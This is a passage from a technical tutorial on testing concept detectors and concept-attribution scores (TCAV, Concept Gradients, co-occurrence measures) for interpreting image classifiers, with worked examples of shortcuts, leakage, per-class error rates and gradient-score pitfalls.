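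Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also mapped each position's contribution onto the images, which can reveal unsuspected shortcuts. The probe for "car" responded to road as well as wheels. The probe for "building" often responded to the upper corner of the picture, possibly because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. Looking at the images with the highest outputs gave a general impression of what a probe had learned but was less effective at exposing such shortcuts.

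A flawed probe can still give a useful score. Moving the activations in the "dog" direction raised the outputs for dog breeds about 70% of the time and most other outputs about half the time, whichever kind of probe was used. But at several other late layers, the effect on dog breeds was not clearly different from the effect on other classes, even though concepts usually become easier to detect in later layers. Held-out accuracy, which Bai and colleagues use to decide how much of a network to retrain, is therefore not enough for choosing a layer.

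### What carries over to other detectors

These experiments cover only linear probes, one network and objects that can be outlined. The perfect separation of the training images and the benefit of pooling depend on how a probe works, so they provide little evidence about a separately trained network. Hard accuracy requires only the detector's decisions, so the analyst can measure it for any detector, including a vision-language model. The segmentation score requires a linear probe, but for other detectors the analyst can achieve the same purpose by covering the object and checking whether the detector's output falls.

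Experiments that cover parts of an image suggest that fully trained networks also miss the intended concept. The networks tested were concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of concepts and then predict the class from those concepts alone. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) covered birds' tails in CUB photographs. Even large masks hardly changed confident predictions about the tail's colour and shape, which suggests that the model inferred the tail from other parts, such as the chest. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examined models that could use only local features and found that they relied on the head to predict concepts about the body, wing and tail, a shortcut that CUB's species-level labels encourage.

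Texture, colour and style are harder to test by covering part of the image, because they have no outline. For "striped", the analyst can instead compare photographs of the same kind of object, such as a shirt, with and without stripes.

### Negative examples from sibling categories

A detector can respond to the right part of the image and still represent too broad a concept. Suppose a "golden retriever" detector marks every dog. It makes no mistakes when tested against trucks, trees and cats, so the results can't distinguish it from a true golden retriever detector. The test needs other dog breeds, which are siblings of the golden retriever because they share its parent category, "dog".

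*LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (Hoang, Vu and Thai, 2024) describes a way to produce such images automatically. The paper aims to name the concept that a single unit in a network responds to, and then check the name.

1. Ask a language model for the parent category of the concept and then, in the same prompt, for five other categories with that parent.
2. For each sibling, ask for two pairs of captions. In each pair, one caption describes a picture that contains the concept but not the sibling, and the other describes the reverse.
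3. Give each caption to an image generator and make five pictures, for a total of 50 with the concept and 50 with its siblings.
4. Compare every concept picture with every sibling picture, and calculate the share of the 2,500 pairs in which the concept picture produces the higher output.

The score is the AUC with siblings as the negative examples, so random guessing would give 0.5. A CLIP unit labelled "NFL team merchandise" scored 0.984, with tennis team merchandise among the siblings.

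The language model sometimes gave a parent that was too broad. For "red sedans", it tended to give "cars" instead of "sedans of a particular colour", which makes the siblings too easy to tell apart. It also sometimes gave a sibling that overlapped with the concept, such as "rectangles" for "lines". A correct line detector would then score lower for responding to the edges of a rectangle. Hoang and colleagues reduced both problems by including examples in the prompt. They used LLaMA 2 13B, which dates from 2023. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but checking five siblings takes little time.

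WordNet already lists siblings for the concepts it contains, and ImageNet has photographs of many of those siblings. Generated pictures are most useful for concepts like "red sedan" that have no WordNet entry. A good result on generated pictures is weaker evidence than one on photographs, since a detector may treat the two differently. The analyst should also measure the false-positive rate on siblings at the threshold that the co-occurrence score will use. A detector could give every golden retriever a higher output than every Labrador, for an AUC of 1, and still label all the Labradors as golden retrievers at that threshold.

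Testing a detector on sibling negatives shows whether it is too broad. The house-cat detector from the first section is too narrow, so it would pass a test against dogs and bears. To find this fault, the analyst has to measure the detector's sensitivity on each child class of "feline", including cheetahs and lions.

### Error rates within each predicted class

Sensitivity has to be measured separately for each class because an average can hide poor detection in some classes. Suppose 80 of 100 feline test photographs show house cats and the other 20 show wild cats. A detector that finds 95% of the house cats and 20% of the wild cats has an overall sensitivity of 80%. Using that figure for every class would understate the detector's sensitivity for house cat classes such as "Persian cat" and overstate it fourfold for wild cat classes such as "cheetah".

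The relevant groups are the classes that the target predicts, even where its predictions are wrong, since a co-occurrence score compares the detector's decision d with the prediction h. In the class-conditioned score of Feng and colleagues, the analyst averages the concept over only those images that the target assigns to the class. For each class k, the analyst therefore needs two rates:

- sensitivity in k: among images that the target assigns to k and that contain the concept, the share that the detector marks;
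- false-positive rate in k: among images that the target assigns to k and that lack the concept, the share that the detector marks.

If these rates differ between classes, the detector's mistakes shift the classes' scores by different amounts.

The false-positive rate is especially likely to vary. The non-feline images that the target assigns to "Persian cat" show things that resemble Persian cats, such as flat-faced, long-haired dogs. A detector that shares the target's layers may well classify these dogs as feline too. Its false-positive rate could be 2% over all non-feline images but 70% over those the target assigns to "Persian cat".

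Such images can also be scarce. If the target assigns 500 images to "Persian cat" and only ten of them lack a feline, the analyst has only those ten to estimate the false-positive rate from. If the detector marks three of them, the estimate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. If it marked 90 out of 100 such images, the interval would be much narrower, from about 82% to 95%. Reporting a wide interval is better than substituting the overall rate, which comes from easier images. The ten images will have little effect on a class-conditioned score, because they make up only 2% of the class.

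These measurements should use a random sample of the images the analyst wants to explain, since a detector's error rates can change with the camera, the cropping or the mix of animals. Someone also has to look at each image and label it. Published concept labels are often unsuitable for this. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the ten datasets most used to develop concept bottleneck models and found noisy concept labels in six of them, including CUB. In CUB, annotators could also mark an attribute as "not visible", which leaves its value unknown.

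### Extra information in graded outputs

A detector's numerical output g can contain information about things other than its concept, even when its yes/no decisions are perfect. Researchers call this leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it with handwritten digits. The researchers removed all the fours and fives from the images and trained a network to output the probabilities that a digit was a four and that it was a five. They then trained a second network to predict from these two numbers alone whether the digit was odd or even. The second network reached 69% accuracy. With the true concept labels instead, it could have done no better than 50%, because both labels were always "no" and half of the digits were even.

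The first network's training had nothing to do with odd and even numbers. Its outputs were still informative because they depend on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four". A digit that looks slightly like a four gets a slightly higher output than one that looks nothing like a four, so the output contains some information about the digit's shape. Both outputs correlated strongly with the main direction in which the digits varied (−0.72 and −0.67), and that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy.

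Leakage also occurs with meaningless concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues divided images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 at random and trained a network to predict which side of each division an image fell on. With ten divisions, the true yes/no labels predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 73% accuracy, and the network's graded outputs did so with 83%. With 100 divisions, the accuracies were 78% and 92%. The labels are more accurate than guessing because a random division happens to put more even digits on one side, but the further gain from the graded outputs is leakage.

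Both experiments used a second network trained to exploit the leaked information. A co-occurrence score that averages the product of d and h can make much less use of it. The risk is greater when an analyst uses g in place of d, or fits a regression that predicts the target's output from the graded outputs of several detectors. In the regression, "feline" could appear important because the "feline" detector's output also indicates how furry the animal is.

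Later work has defined and measured leakage more precisely. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, uses mutual information, I, to distinguish two forms. Let G be the detector's output, C the concept's true label, C′ another concept and Y the class. In inter-concept leakage, the output carries more information about another concept than the true label does, so I(G; C′) > I(C; C′). In task leakage, it carries more information about the class, so I(G; Y) > I(C; Y). *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) turns the second comparison into a score that is zero if the learned concepts are no more informative about the class than the true labels, and close to one if they are much more informative.

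Attempts to remove leakage have had mixed results. Mahinpei and colleagues found that making the concept outputs uncorrelated did not prevent leakage, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* identified four design choices that let class information into the concept outputs, and removing all four reduced that information to the level in the labels. The two most important were using features that draw on the whole image and training on the class labels along with the concepts. A separately trained detector avoids joint training, unless it starts from the target's weights.

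Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is desirable, because a list of concepts rarely contains everything needed to predict the class. With only 22 of the CUB concepts, a model that allowed leakage classified 73% of the birds correctly, compared with 48% for a model designed to prevent it. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well. This is a good argument for leakage in models that have to predict the class from concepts, but it does not apply to a detector that explains another network, because the detector does not need to predict the class.

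An analyst can test for leakage by holding the concept constant and checking whether, among images without felines, the feline output predicts the target's classification. It will to some extent, because a fox resembles a cat more than a truck does. To find out whether this matters, the analyst can calculate the score once with g and once with d. If the conclusion changes, the yes/no version, d, is safer. Thresholding does not remove all leakage, since d may still wrongly mark more foxes than trucks as felines, but the analyst can detect this from the error rates by class.

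### The tests in order

The tests below start with those whose failure would make the later ones pointless. An analyst who retrains the detector after a failure should repeat the earlier tests, replacing any images used in the retraining with new ones.

1. **Have two people label a sample of the images to be explained.** If they often disagree, the concept needs a clearer definition, and no detector can be right or wrong about it yet.
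2. **Measure sensitivity and false-positive rate on ordinary held-out images.** A failure means that the detector has not learned to recognise the concept. It may need more examples, an earlier layer or a nonlinear probe.
3. **Test the concept without its usual surroundings, and the surroundings without the concept.** A high false-positive rate on the surroundings indicates a shortcut. Low sensitivity in unusual surroundings may also mean that those images are harder. In the first case, the analyst should add such images to the training set, or state that the score describes a mixture of the concept and its surroundings.
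4. **Cover the object, or map the detector's evidence.** If the output hardly changes when the object disappears, the detector infers the concept from something else. The map may show what that is, and the analyst can then repeat step 3 for it.
5. **Test sibling categories as negatives and every child class as positives.** Errors on siblings mean that the detector is too broad, and missed child classes mean that it is too narrow. If retraining does not help, the analyst should rename the concept to match what the detector recognises, for example "dog" instead of "golden retriever".
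6. **Measure both error rates within each class the target predicts.** If they differ, scores for different classes are not comparable without a correction. If a class has too few labelled images to estimate a rate, its score remains provisional.
7. **Hold the concept constant and check whether the graded output still predicts the target's class.** If it does, and the score changes when d replaces g, the analyst should not attribute the graded score to the concept alone.

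## Scores that compare gradients, and how detector errors change them

A detector that passes these tests can still produce a wrong gradient score. The tests mostly check the detector's decisions, but a gradient score depends on the direction in which the detector's output rises fastest. Two detectors can make the same decisions on every photograph even though their outputs rise fastest in different directions.

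### The change in the output per unit of the concept

Bai and colleagues ask by how much the target's output changes when the concept increases slightly. Suppose first that an image is a single number x. A small change in x changes the target's output at the rate f′(x) and the detector's output at the rate g′(x). By the chain rule, the change in f per unit of g is

df/dg = f′(x) / g′(x).

If the Persian cat logit rises at a rate of 0.6 and the feline output rises at a rate of 2, the logit rises by 0.3 for each unit the feline output rises.

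A real image consists of thousands of numbers, as do the hidden-layer activations that the two models share. A small change Δx alters g by about ∇g · Δx, the sum of each entry's change multiplied by the rate at which g changes with that entry. Many different changes raise g by the same amount. With ∇g = (3, 4) and ∇f = (1, 2), every change in this table raises g by 1.

| Change Δx | Length of the change | Effect on g | Effect on f |
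|---|---|---|---|
| (0.12, 0.16) | 0.20 | +1 | +0.44 |
| (0.52, −0.14) | 0.54 | +1 | +0.24 |
| (1.32, −0.74) | 1.51 | +1 | −0.16 |

The second and third changes equal the first plus a multiple of (0.4, −0.3). This vector is perpendicular to ∇g, so adding it changes f but does not change g. Choosing the multiple can therefore produce any effect on f, and the effect of "more feline" on the logit is undefined until the analyst specifies which change to make.

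Bai and colleagues choose the smallest. A part perpendicular to ∇g only adds length, so the smallest change points straight along ∇g. The change that raises g by 1 is Δx = ∇g / ‖∇g‖², where ‖∇g‖ is the gradient's length. Its effect on f is the Concept Gradient:

∇f · Δx = (∇g · ∇f) / ‖∇g‖².

In the example, this is 11/25 = 0.44, the value in the first row.

They argue for the smallest change because it leaves out whatever is irrelevant to the concept. For example, changing only an object's colour isolates the effect of colour, while changing its shape as well does not. This works if colour and shape correspond to perpendicular directions in the layer. Otherwise, the smallest change that raises the colour detector's output also alters the shape a little. Which change is smallest also depends on the units of the activations, and this can affect the sign.

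### Scores that drop the size or the sign

TCAV keeps only the sign of the comparison. Its detector is a linear probe with weights v, so ∇g equals v for every image. For each image of a class, Kim and colleagues compute the directional derivative

S(x) = (∇f · v) / ‖v‖,

the rate at which the class's logit rises as the activations move in the probe's direction. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. For a linear detector, the Concept Gradient equals S(x)/‖v‖, so the two always have the same sign on a given image.

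Counting signs limits the effect of a few extreme images on the score, but discards the strength of the concept's influence. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a golf ball classifier for which "grass" and "dimples" could have the same TCAV score even if one contributes far more. The score can also indicate a positive influence when the average of S(x) is negative. If S(x) is +0.1 for nine images and −2 for a tenth, the TCAV score is 0.9, but the average is −0.11.

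TCAV scores near 0.5 need to be compared with the scores of unrelated classes. In the "dog" test by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, a small constant shift explained most of the difference in TCAV scores between two kinds of probe. Such a shift can move a class's score from 0.49 to 0.52 even if the target doesn't change.

The squared cosine drops the sign instead. Jin, Garneau and Fletcher (2023), in *Feature Gradient Flow for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, measure how closely the two gradients lie along the same line:

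(∇g · ∇f)² / (‖∇g‖² ‖∇f‖²).

The squared cosine is 1 if the gradients point in the same or exactly opposite directions, and 0 if they are perpendicular. Jin and colleagues square the cosine because they want to know whether a classifier uses a feature, not whether the feature raises or lowers its output. A concept that supports "Persian cat" and one that counts equally strongly against it get the same score.

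They applied the measure to a network that predicts from CT scans whether a head or neck tumour will spread. The features were calculated with exact formulas, so there was no detector error. The average squared cosine was 0.038 for the tumour's extent, 0.013 for its elongation and 0.0008 for overall brightness. For comparison, a random direction in an image of 512 × 512 pixels has an expected squared cosine of 1/262,144, or 0.0000038, and they measured 0.0000036 for random features. The value for tumour extent is about 10,000 times as large. Random pixel noise is a weak baseline, though, because almost any smooth feature of a scan probably aligns better with a trained network's gradient.

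| Score | Sign | Size | Effect of multiplying g by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Gradient | Kept | Change in f per unit of g | A tenth as large |
| Directional derivative S(x) | Kept | Change in f per unit of distance in the layer | None |
| TCAV | Direction for most images | Lost | None |
| Squared cosine | Lost | Share of the target's squared gradient | None |

### A test with known derivatives

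Bai and colleagues checked the formula on a problem whose answer they knew. The problem had two inputs, x₀ and x₁, each between −1.65 and 1.65, and two concepts, c₀ = sin(0.5388x₀) and c₁ = sin(0.9198x₁). The target was y = 0.3633c₀ + 0.2271c₁, so the correct scores are 0.3633 and 0.2271 for every input. They trained one network to predict y and two more to predict the concepts, then compared the Concept Gradient with scores from linear probes at three hidden layers of the first network.

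The mean squared error was 0.0036 for the Concept Gradient and 0.0347 for the best linear probe. The other two probes had errors of 0.0564 and 0.0663.

The sine curve flattens towards the ends of the range. At x₁ = 1.65, c₁ and its contribution to y both change with x₁ at only about 5% of their rates in the middle. The Concept Gradient divides one rate by the other, so the flattening cancels. A linear probe has the same direction and length everywhere, so it can't capture the changing slope unless the hidden layer has already made the relationship linear.

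The size of the advantage is harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues scored the probes with S(x), which measures the effect per unit of distance in the layer, while the correct answer is per unit of the concept. Some of the probes' error may come from this difference in units. The Concept Gradient's mean squared error was 0.0036, but giving both concepts the same score of 0.295 would have produced an error of only 0.0046. The test also avoids the usual difficulties because each concept depends on a separate input and the concept values contain no mistakes.

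A fixed direction can also fail when examples of a concept form separate clusters. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) describes a layer in which straight boundaries can separate tigers, lions, cows and zebras, but no straight boundary separates striped from unstriped animals. Suppose lions lie at (−1, 1), tigers at (1, 1), cows at (1, −1) and zebras at (−1, −1). Adding stripes then means moving right from a lion to a tiger, but left from a cow to a zebra. A nonlinear detector can have a different gradient at each animal, whereas a linear probe has to use the same direction for both changes.

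### A shortcut in the gradient

Suppose the first activation in a layer measures how cow-like an animal is and the second how much grass the picture contains. The target's logit for "sheep" falls slightly when the animal looks more like a cow and rises with grass, so ∇f = (−0.2, 1). The human concept "cow" has the direction (1, 0), which gives a score of −0.2. A detector that also relies on grass might have the gradient (0.9, 0.4). Its score is

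(0.9 × −0.2 + 0.4 × 1) / (0.9² + 0.4²) = 0.22 / 0.97 ≈ +0.23.

An analyst would conclude that looking like a cow makes "sheep" more likely, which is a sign error.

This detector is mostly right, since the cosine similarity between its gradient and the true direction is 0.91. But the score's sign changes once the detector's weight on grass exceeds a fifth of its weight on the cow, when the cosine similarity is still 0.98. Such a small misalignment is enough because the target's gradient is nearly perpendicular to the concept direction. Their squared cosine is 0.038, which happens to match the value Jin and colleagues measured for tumour extent. At that value, an error of 11 degrees in the detector's direction can reverse the sign, and for overall brightness less than 2 degrees would be enough. These are worst cases, and a random error of that size would hardly affect the score in a layer with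 thousands of activations. An error caused by a shortcut is more dangerous because the target often uses the same accompanying feature, so the error points partly along the target's gradient.

The photographs without the concept influence the direction as much as those with it. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept activation vectors* that, for probes that use the difference between the two groups' averages, the expected direction is the average for the concept minus the average for everything else. If 90% of the cow photographs and 10% of the others contain grass, the direction is (1, 0.9) − (0, 0.1) = (1, 0.8), and the score for "sheep" is +0.37. If the analyst keeps the same cow photographs but uses counterexamples of which 90% show grass, the direction is (1, 0) and the score is −0.2.

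Schnoor and colleagues also show how far someone could exploit this dependence. They search for a concept vector that gives as many images as possible a chosen sign, which pushes the TCAV score towards 0 or 1. They demonstrate the attack on a three-class image classifier. The attack works in activation space, so it shows a worst case rather than the error to expect from ordinary photographs.

Rane and colleagues trained a skin-cancer classifier on photographs in which 40% of the melanomas carried a microscope artifact. They then measured the importance of a timestamp, which should be close to zero because no training photograph contained one. Across the test collections, the correlation between the timestamp and the artifact rose from 0.32 to 0.95. A score from ordinary concept vectors gave the timestamp between 0.5% and 11% of the total importance, and a version designed to ignore unrelated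 signals gave it about 9%. An even split among the 18 concepts and classes would give each 5.6%. A timestamp detector that partly recognises the artifact would explain the high values, since the classifier does use the artifact. It explains less well why the ordinary score jumped between neighbouring collections.

If the detector has learned a shortcut, the score changes when the analyst replaces the surroundings in the training photographs. Another sign is a positive score for a class that shares only the surroundings, such as a positive "cow" score for "golf course". The remedy is to retrain the detector on cows away from grass and grass without cows. If the analyst can add the concept to an image or remove it, they can compute the concept's direction directly from the change in activations between the two versions. Pahde and colleagues used such pairs as the standard for judging their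 probes.

### Noise from a small number of examples

A detector's direction also varies by chance with the photographs in its training set. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the variance of a TCAV-style sensitivity falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random counterexamples, so four times as many counterexamples halve the typical error. The paper confirms the trend for a zebra image over ten repetitions. The variance also depends on the target's gradient, because noise in the detector changes the sensitivity only in directions that affect f.

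More counterexamples can't remove the noise that comes from the concept photographs. When the direction is the difference between the two groups' averages, Schnoor and colleagues give its variance as the sum of two parts, one for each group, and each part shrinks as its own group grows. If both groups vary equally and the analyst has 30 concept photographs, increasing the counterexamples from 30 to 500 cuts the variance by 47%, and an unlimited number would cut the remainder by only 6%. Kim and colleagues retrain against new counterexamples but keep the same concept photographs, so the variation they measure leaves out the part due to the concept photographs.

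When this problem occurs, the score changes sign between detectors trained on different random samples of both groups. Collecting more concept photographs fixes this. Until then, the analyst should report the spread across samples along with the score.

### Activations that only cancel noise

The probe in the first section subtracts lighting, which is what *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) calls a suppressor. In the paper's version, the first activation is s + d and the second is d, where s is the signal and d is a disturbance. The detector x₁ − x₂ has the gradient (1, −1). For a target that uses only the second activation, ∇f = (0, 1) and the score is −0.5 instead of zero.

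For linear models, the known remedy is to multiply the detector's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how each pair of activations varies together. If s has a variance of 1 and d of 4, the calculation is

(5 × 1 + 4 × −1, 4 × 1 + 4 × −1) = (1, 0).

This is the direction in which the activations change, on average, when the signal changes. The analyst doesn't need to compute the full matrix, because each entry of the direction is the covariance of one activation with the detector's output. If a is this corrected direction, the score (a · ∇f) / (a · ∇g) still gives the effect of raising the detector's output by one unit, and here it is correctly zero.

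Gjølbye and colleagues extend the correction to nonlinear models by giving more weight to images close to the one under study. On artificial images where they knew which pixels mattered, their method highlighted fewer irrelevant pixels than standard heatmaps did. They tested explanations of single models, so their results do not show how well the correction works for a concept detector's gradient.

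The correction makes a shortcut worse. Suppose a perfect cow detector has the gradient (1, 0), and cows and grass have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8. The corrected direction is (1, 0.8), because grass tends to be present when the detector's output is high. The score for "sheep" then changes from the correct −0.2 to +0.6. An analyst should apply the correction only to images in which the concept varies independently of its surroundings. If the correction changes a score's sign in those images, the detector probably uses some activations only to cancel noise. In ordinary photographs, the sign change could equally come from a shortcut.

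### Two features that always agree

The detector that recognised sheep by their wool had a gradient score near zero because the target used their outline. The score can be zero even if the two models agree on every photograph. Suppose every feline photograph shows both a feline face and a feline coat, and every other photograph shows neither. The feature x₁ is +1 if the face is present and −1 if it is absent, and x₂ is defined the same way for the coat. The target uses the face, so f = x₁ and ∇f = (1, 0). The detector uses the coat, so g = x₂ and ∇g = (0, 1). The two outputs are identical for every photograph, but the gradients are perpendicular, so the score is zero.

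The calculation is correct for a change in the coat alone, but no photograph in the collection has one feature without the other. Both features change between the non-feline and feline photographs, and f rises by one unit for each unit that g rises.

This problem shows up as a near-zero gradient score together with a strong correlation between f and g. The score may also jump when the analyst retrains the detector with a different random seed, if one detector learns the coat and another the face. In this example, averaging the scores of two such detectors gives 0.5. Averaging their outputs before computing the score gives g = (x₁ + x₂)/2, with gradient (0.5, 0.5), so the score is 0.5/0.5 = 1. A linear probe with a penalty on large weights also gives 1, because it divides its weight evenly between two identical features. Starting the detector from the target's weights or comparing the gradients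 at a later layer can also help.

The covariance correction gives 1 here as well, since the corrected direction is (1, 1). As in the grass example, two features occur together, and the detector uses one while the target uses the other. The correction succeeds here and fails with grass because people regard a feline's face and coat as parts of the concept but do not regard grass as part of a cow. Neither the gradients nor the correlations contain that distinction, so the analyst has to decide which features belong to the concept before choosing whether to correct the score.

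### Probabilities in place of logits

Many programs return a detector's probability p instead of its logit g. For a yes/no detector, p = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), and the gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of g. The Concept Gradient contains the detector's gradient once in the numerator and twice in the denominator, so replacing g with p multiplies the score by 1/(p(1 − p)).

| Detector's probability p | Factor |
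|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 101 |
| 0.999 | 1,001 |

The factor is positive, so each image's score keeps its sign, but the average can change sign. Suppose nine images have p = 0.5 and a logit-based score of −0.1, while a tenth has p = 0.99 and a score of +0.1. The average is −0.08 with logits but about +0.65 with probabilities, because the image for which the detector is most certain outweighs the other nine. The probability-based score also describes the effect of raising p by a full unit, although p can rise by only 0.01 from 0.99.

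A symptom of this problem is an average that depends on a handful of images with extreme probabilities. Taking the gradient of the logit instead of the probability fixes it. TCAV and the squared cosine are unaffected, because the factor does not change the sign that TCAV uses and cancels in the cosine.

A concept's score depends on the scale of its detector's logits, so the sizes of different concepts' scores are not directly comparable. For example, if longer training doubles all of one detector's logits, that concept's score halves. An analyst can reduce this problem by dividing each detector's logits by the difference between their averages for images with and without the concept. One unit then means roughly the same thing for every detector, though the score still describes only a small step.

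Kim and colleagues define a class's sensitivity to a concept with the class's logit, whereas Crabbé and van der Schaar use its predicted probability. With several classes, a concept can raise a class's logit and lower its probability. Suppose an image has a probability of 50% for each of two breeds, Persian and Siamese, and becoming more feline raises the Persian logit at a rate of 1 and the Siamese logit at a rate of 3. The Persian probability then changes at a rate of 0.5 × (1 − 2) = −0.5, where 2 is the average of the two logit rates. The logit measures the evidence for a breed, but the probability also depends on the evidence for the other breeds. A concept as broad as "feline" supports many classes at once, so the two sensitivities can easily have opposite signs. A report of the score should therefore state which output the analyst used.

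### Dividing by the norm or by its square

The Concept Gradient divides by the squared length of ∇g, while TCAV's directional derivative divides by the length. Bai and colleagues construct a network in which this difference reverses the ranking of two concepts. The output is y = 0.1x₀ + x₁, and the concepts are c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₁, so the correct scores are 0.1 for c₀ and 1 for c₁.

The network's first layer divides x₀ by 100 and leaves x₁ unchanged, so h₀ = 0.01x₀ and h₁ = x₁. A later layer reverses the scaling. In terms of the first layer's outputs, c₀ = 100h₀, c₁ = h₁ and y = 10h₀ + h₁.

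| Concept | ∇g | ∇f | ∇g · ∇f | Divided by ‖∇g‖ | Divided by ‖∇g‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₀ | (100, 0) | (10, 1) | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| c₁ | (0, 1) | (10, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing by the length makes c₀ look ten times as important as c₁, when it is only a tenth as important, because a step of fixed length in this layer is a very large change in x₀ but an ordinary one in x₁. Dividing by the square of the length instead converts the result back to units of the concept.

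On the bird photographs, the choice made almost no difference. The share of labelled attributes in the top 30 was 98% whether Bai and colleagues divided by the length, by its square, by both gradients' lengths or by nothing. They suggest that gradients in trained networks rarely differ so much in length. They also trained all their detectors with the same procedure, so an analyst who combines detectors from different sources has less reason to expect similar lengths.

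Squaring does not fully solve the problem, because the smallest change still depends on the units of the activations. Let g = x₀ + x₁ and f = 2x₀ − x₁. The score is (2 − 1)/2 = +0.5. If a layer stores h₀ = 10x₀ instead of x₀, the gradients become (0.1, 1) and (0.2, −1), and the score is (0.02 − 1)/1.01 = −0.97. Both models still compute the same outputs, but the smallest change that raises g is now almost entirely a change in x₁. Bai and colleagues avoid this problem in their example because each concept depends on only one input. They acknowledge in their conclusion that the method depends on how the network represents the input.

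The symptom is a ranking or a sign that changes when the analyst rescales the activations without changing either model's output. Dividing by ‖∇g‖² fixes the ranking when each concept involves a single activation. Otherwise, the analyst can first divide every activation by its standard deviation across the images, so that a step of length 1 represents a similar amount of ordinary variation in any activation. Pahde and colleagues found that rescaling the activations also brought the directions of standard probes closer to the true ones. The scale then depends on the chosen images instead of the network's arbitrary internal units, and the analyst can report that choice.

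### Small steps and large changes

All these scores measure the effect of an infinitely small change to an existing image. People who ask whether a classifier relies on stripes usually want to know what would happen without them, and the derivative may not show that. Suppose the zebra logit depends on the amount of striping s as 5 tanh(s), which rises steeply and then levels off. For a zebra with s = 3, the stripes have already raised the logit almost as far as they can, so the slope is only 0.05 and the score is close to zero. Extending that slope back to s = 0 predicts that removing the stripes would lower the logit by 0.15, but the logit would actually fall by almost 5.

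The sign can also be misleading. Suppose a "tabby cat" logit is 4s − s², where s is the amount of striping, so that some striping supports the class and too much counts against it. The slope at s = 1 is +2, but increasing s to 5 lowers the logit from 3 to −5.

One response is to add up gradients along a path. De Santis and colleagues start with all of a layer's activations at zero, move in a straight line to the image's activations, and collect the target's gradient at 300 points. The contributions of all the activations then add up to the difference in the logit between the two ends, so they include earlier changes in the logit even if it is flat near the image. They weight these contributions by how strongly each feature in the layer corresponds to the concept. However, their method keeps only positive contributions, so it can't identify a concept that counts against the class. An all-zero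 layer also differs from the activations that a picture of a zebra without stripes would produce.

Jin and colleagues follow the target's gradient from the image to the boundary where its prediction changes, and measure the alignment along that path. For tumour extent, the score was 0.034 along the path and 0.038 at the image itself. For tumour elongation, it was 0.004 along the path, about a third of the 0.013 at the image. The path still follows the target's gradient rather than a change in the concept, and it may pass through images unlike any real scan. Bai and colleagues restrict their score to small changes and state that predicting the effect of larger ones requires intervening on the input. For stripes, this means running the classifier on a picture with the stripes removed.

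## Scores that count co-occurrence, and how to correct them

A co-occurrence score uses only the yes/no answers h and d, so the misaligned gradients described in the previous section can't distort it. Wrong answers can still distort it, but they are easier to deal with because an analyst can count them on a labelled sample, calculate how they change the score and remove most of their effect.

### Three measures and three axioms

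Here c is +1 for an image that contains the concept and −1 for one that doesn't, and E is an average over images. Feng and colleagues define three measures, each between −1 and +1.

- The **symmetric measure**, E[hc], is the share of images on which prediction and concept agree minus the share on which they disagree.
- The **class-conditioned measure**, E[c | h = 1], averages the concept over the images that the target assigns to the class. It is +1 if all of them contain the concept, so Feng and colleagues interpret it as the concept's necessity for the class.
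- The **concept-conditioned measure**, E[h | c = 1], averages the prediction over the images that contain the concept. It is +1 if the target assigns all of them to the class, which they interpret as sufficiency.

They derive these measures from three axioms. Linearity requires the score to be a sum of contributions from single images, each of which depends only on that image. Recursivity requires the score to stay the same when an image is replaced with two others that have the same h and c and split its probability between them. These two axioms imply that the score has the form Σ p(x) · u(h(x), c(x)) for some function u, where p(x) is the image's probability. The similarity axiom requires u to be high when h and c are close and low when they are far apart.

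Many functions satisfy the third axiom, so the axioms don't determine a unique measure. The two conditioned measures also fit the first axiom only loosely, because they divide by the number of images in the class or with the concept, which makes each image's contribution depend on how many such images there are.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a classifier labels 100,000 photographs correctly, 100 from each of 1,000 classes. Thirteen of the classes are felines and three are wolves.

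| Measure for the class "Persian cat" | Concept "feline" | Concept "wolf" |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | +0.976 | +0.992 |
| Class-conditioned | +1 | −1 |
| Concept-conditioned | −0.85 | −1 |

The symmetric measure ranks "wolf" above "feline". Nearly every photograph shows neither a Persian cat nor the concept, and the measure counts each such photograph as an agreement. Wolves are rarer than felines, so they cause fewer disagreements. Subtracting the product of the averages, E[h]E[c], removes this effect and gives the covariance of h and c, which is +0.004 for "feline" and very slightly negative for "wolf".

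The conditioned measures have a different problem with zero. A class-conditioned score of zero means that half of the class's images contain the concept. A concept found in 30% of a class's images and 2% of all others therefore scores −0.40, despite being strongly associated with the class. The analyst should compare a concept's scores across classes before interpreting the sign of any one of them.

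### Association without reliance

None of the three measures can show that the target relies on the concept, because two classifiers that make the same predictions get the same scores even if they rely on different features.

Comparing models that make different mistakes is somewhat more informative. Feng and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a random forest to recognise 20 kinds of object, and both reached 87% accuracy. Among images containing leather, the random forest predicted "chair" more often than the logistic regression did, and its rate differed from the actual share of chairs. This suggests that leather makes the random forest more likely to predict "chair", although something else that appears alongside leather could have the same effect.

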